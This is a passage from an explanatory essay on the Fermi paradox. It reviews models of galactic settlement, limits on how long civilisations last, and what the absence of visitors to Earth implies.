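If T_l is one million years and settlements last four million, three-quarters of the suitable systems are occupied at any time. If settlements last less than a million years, they die before they can replace themselves and the whole network disappears. A settlement counts as dead when it stops sending out ships, so a lasting loss of interest in launching them has the same effect as extinction.

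For the galaxy to be inhabited but mostly empty, with X between 0 and 10 per cent, settlements must last longer than T_l, but by no more than 11 per cent. It would be a strange coincidence for this to hold across the whole galaxy, but such a close match was less necessary in the simulations. In one run, settlements lasted 125,000 years and needed 210,000 years on average to found another, so by the formula they should all have died out. But clusters of settled systems, separated by large empty regions, survived where suitable stars happened to lie close together, because neighbours kept resettling each other's dead colonies. In another run with a few lasting clusters, a given system had an 89 per cent chance of going a million years without being settled.

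The Earth could be in such an empty region, or somebody could have settled it long ago. A settlement that lasted 10,000 years and ended four billion years ago would almost certainly have left no trace in the rocks. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues therefore require only that nobody has settled the Earth in the last million years.

They chose that short period because of how long their simulations ran. In one of their examples, where 3 per cent of systems are suitable and settlements last a million years, they put the chance of a million years without a visit at about 10 per cent. If settlers arrived at random, the chance of ten million years without one would be one in ten billion. If the odds were the same in each million years, even the 89 per cent in the run with clusters would fall to 31 per cent over ten million years and to about one in 100,000 over a hundred million. Carroll-Nellenback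 and colleagues expect clusters to make long gaps more likely than this calculation does, but they have not tested it. Their work shows that a settled galaxy is compatible with a recent absence of visitors. It is much less clear that it is compatible with an absence of hundreds of millions of years, and a long-lived technological settlement in that time might well have affected the course of life on Earth.

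### A rate of settlement based on dying stars

Dominik Schleicher and Stefano Bovino took their rate of expansion directly from stellar evolution. In *The Fermi paradox*, they follow the number of planets at four stages: habitable but lifeless, with simple life, with animals on land, and with a civilisation. Civilisations can die out, fall victim to a nearby stellar explosion, or settle other planets at a rate of

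N_new / 10 billion years,

where 10 billion years is the Sun's main-sequence lifetime and N_new is the number of colonies that a civilisation would found in that time if it lasted. A dying star, they suggest, gives a reason for "at least a few".

Colonies affect the total only if a typical civilisation lasts long enough to found one, which means that

10 billion years / N_new < the civilisation's lifetime.

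If N_new is 3, this requires lifetimes of more than 3.3 billion years. Schleicher and Bovino's main example sets N_new far higher, at 1,000, but its civilisations last only a million years. One colony every ten million years is still too few, because nine out of ten civilisations die before founding any. When they raised N_new to 10,000, the number of civilisations grew about tenfold, and at 30,000 nearly every habitable planet had one. The rate that filled the galaxy is therefore thousands of times higher than a dying star can explain.

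The main example ends with about ten million civilisations, nearly all of which arose independently. The nearest would then be about 80 light years away, which seems hard to reconcile with decades without a detected signal, unless civilisations do not send any. The estimate depends on guesses based on Earth's history, including that a civilisation appears about 200 million years after animals move onto land. It falls to about 10,000 if civilisations last only 1,000 years. Stellar explosions changed it by a factor of only two or three.

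### Reasons to stay, and reasons to be alone

John Wolfe of NASA's Ames Research Center made the sceptics' case in the same year as Zuckerman's paper. In *On the Question of Interstellar Travel*, Wolfe (1985) saw three legitimate motives for going to another star: colonisation, survival and curiosity. He expected that any society able to build starships would already have stopped growing and learned to recycle its resources, because otherwise it would have collapsed first. Such a society would gain nothing by exchanging one reliable star for another. To survive, it could move beyond Jupiter while the Sun was a red giant, then closer in once the Sun became a white dwarf, as Gertz also proposed much later. Civilisations could satisfy their curiosity by radio, cheaply and at the speed of light.

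Wolfe also thought interstellar travel was dangerous. At a fifth of the speed of light, hitting a 100-gram particle would release as much energy as a 40-kiloton bomb, and he calculated that a ship would need a shield of more than two million tons. He extrapolated from dust measurements inside the Solar System, so the size of the largest particle is a guess. The impact energy falls with the square of the speed. At 40 kilometres per second, the same particle would release about as much energy as 19 kilograms of TNT, which engineers could plausibly protect a large ship against.

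Slower ships also need less energy. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues cite an estimate by Stephen Ashworth that a ship with 10,000 people, travelling at 5 per cent of the speed of light, would take 6.9 × 10²⁴ joules. A civilisation of 900 billion people spread across its planetary system would need six years to generate that much. The same ship travelling at 40 kilometres per second would have about 140,000 times less kinetic energy. Drake and Wolfe were arguing against fast ships, which a civilisation with a billion years to wait would not need.

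Wolfe's point about motive is stronger, and it does not depend on speed. The usual reply, from Hart, is that the explanation works only if every civilisation feels the same way. The strength of this reply depends on the number of civilisations. If each has one chance in 1,000 of deciding to expand, and they decide independently, the chance that none of 10,000 civilisations expands is about one in 22,000. With ten civilisations, that chance is 99 per cent. Explanations based on what civilisations want are therefore poor if the galaxy has many civilisations but good if it has few.

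Civilisations may also end too early for any of this to matter. The bound of about 5,000 years comes from a short calculation by Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*. They take a million habitable planets like the Earth, suppose that each produces one technological civilisation during a habitable period of five billion years, and get

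N = 1,000,000 × L / 5,000,000,000.

If we are alone at present, N is at most 1 and L is at most 5,000 years. Across their plausible range for the number of planets, 100,000 to 10 million, the upper bound on L varies between 500 and 50,000 years.

The bound is also less strict than it sounds, because silence does not prove that we are alone. Rahvar and Rouhani estimate that two civilisations would need about 200,000 years to find each other, even with ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, and that radio signals take up to 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. They accept that civilisations lasting between 5,000 and 100,000 years could exist at the same time and never meet.

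Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, approach the same problem with probabilities. Their model uses the rates at which life arises, evolves, dies out and becomes able to communicate between stars to calculate the chance that we would have received a signal by now. They find that if the Earth's history is typical, the chance is low and we should expect silence. This result applies only to signals and leaves open why nobody came in the billions of years before radio.

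Crawford thinks this longer history makes the problem serious. Nobody has ever taken over the Earth for their own purposes, or its evolutionary record would look quite different. He sees only two good explanations. Other civilisations may be hiding from us, which astronomers call the zoo hypothesis, or there may have been very few of them, possibly none. He prefers the second, because the first requires every civilisation to stay hidden. He suspects one of the biological steps, such as the origin of life or the evolution of intelligence, is extremely unlikely.

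### What an unvisited Earth is evidence of

The absence of visitors is most informative about civilisations that keep expanding. One that set out a billion years ago, in ships with a range of about 10,000 AU, could have settled most of the galaxy by now, because a new star would have come within range of each settled system about every 27 million years. The absence of visitors suggests that no such civilisation arose, that its settlements died out, or that its settlers avoided this system, but it does not show which.

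The argument from stellar evolution requires much less than this, and the absence of visitors is hardly evidence against it. Even if all 700 million Sun-like stars that have died had a civilisation, and each civilisation moved once to a randomly chosen star, the Sun would probably have had no visitors. Only about one star in 290 would have received migrants on Zuckerman's count of 200 billion stars, and at most one in 50 on Hansen and Zuckerman's census of the Sun's neighbourhood. The Sun's odds would be lower still, since migrants who wanted a lasting home would choose a lighter star. An empty Solar System is therefore almost as likely if civilisations routinely outlive their stars by travelling to new ones as it is if none has ever done so.

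So Fact A gives no good reason to accept or reject the premises that a civilisation can last until its star ages and that it can then reach another star. The silence of the sky constrains the first premise a little, if we take it to mean that no other civilisation exists now. Under Rahvar and Rouhani's formula, civilisations that last a billion years are compatible with that silence only if fewer than one habitable planet in 200,000 ever produces one. Long-lived civilisations could therefore exist but would have to be rare, whereas Zuckerman's argument assumed they were common.

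It is uncertain how much we can conclude even from the silence, because astronomers have searched only a small part of the sky, at a few kinds of wavelength, for a few decades. Crawford recommends searching the Solar System as well, because objects here could have survived from any time in its 4.5-billion-year history, whereas a radio search can find only civilisations whose signals are arriving now. He is especially interested in Alexey Arkhipov's proposal that any civilisation working in space produces debris, and that starlight pushes the smallest fragments out of its system. Some of these fragments could have drifted here and settled in lunar soil. They would be made of unusual alloys and perhaps a thousandth of a millimetre across. Finding them would be evidence that other civilisations had reached space, even if none had ever crossed to another star.
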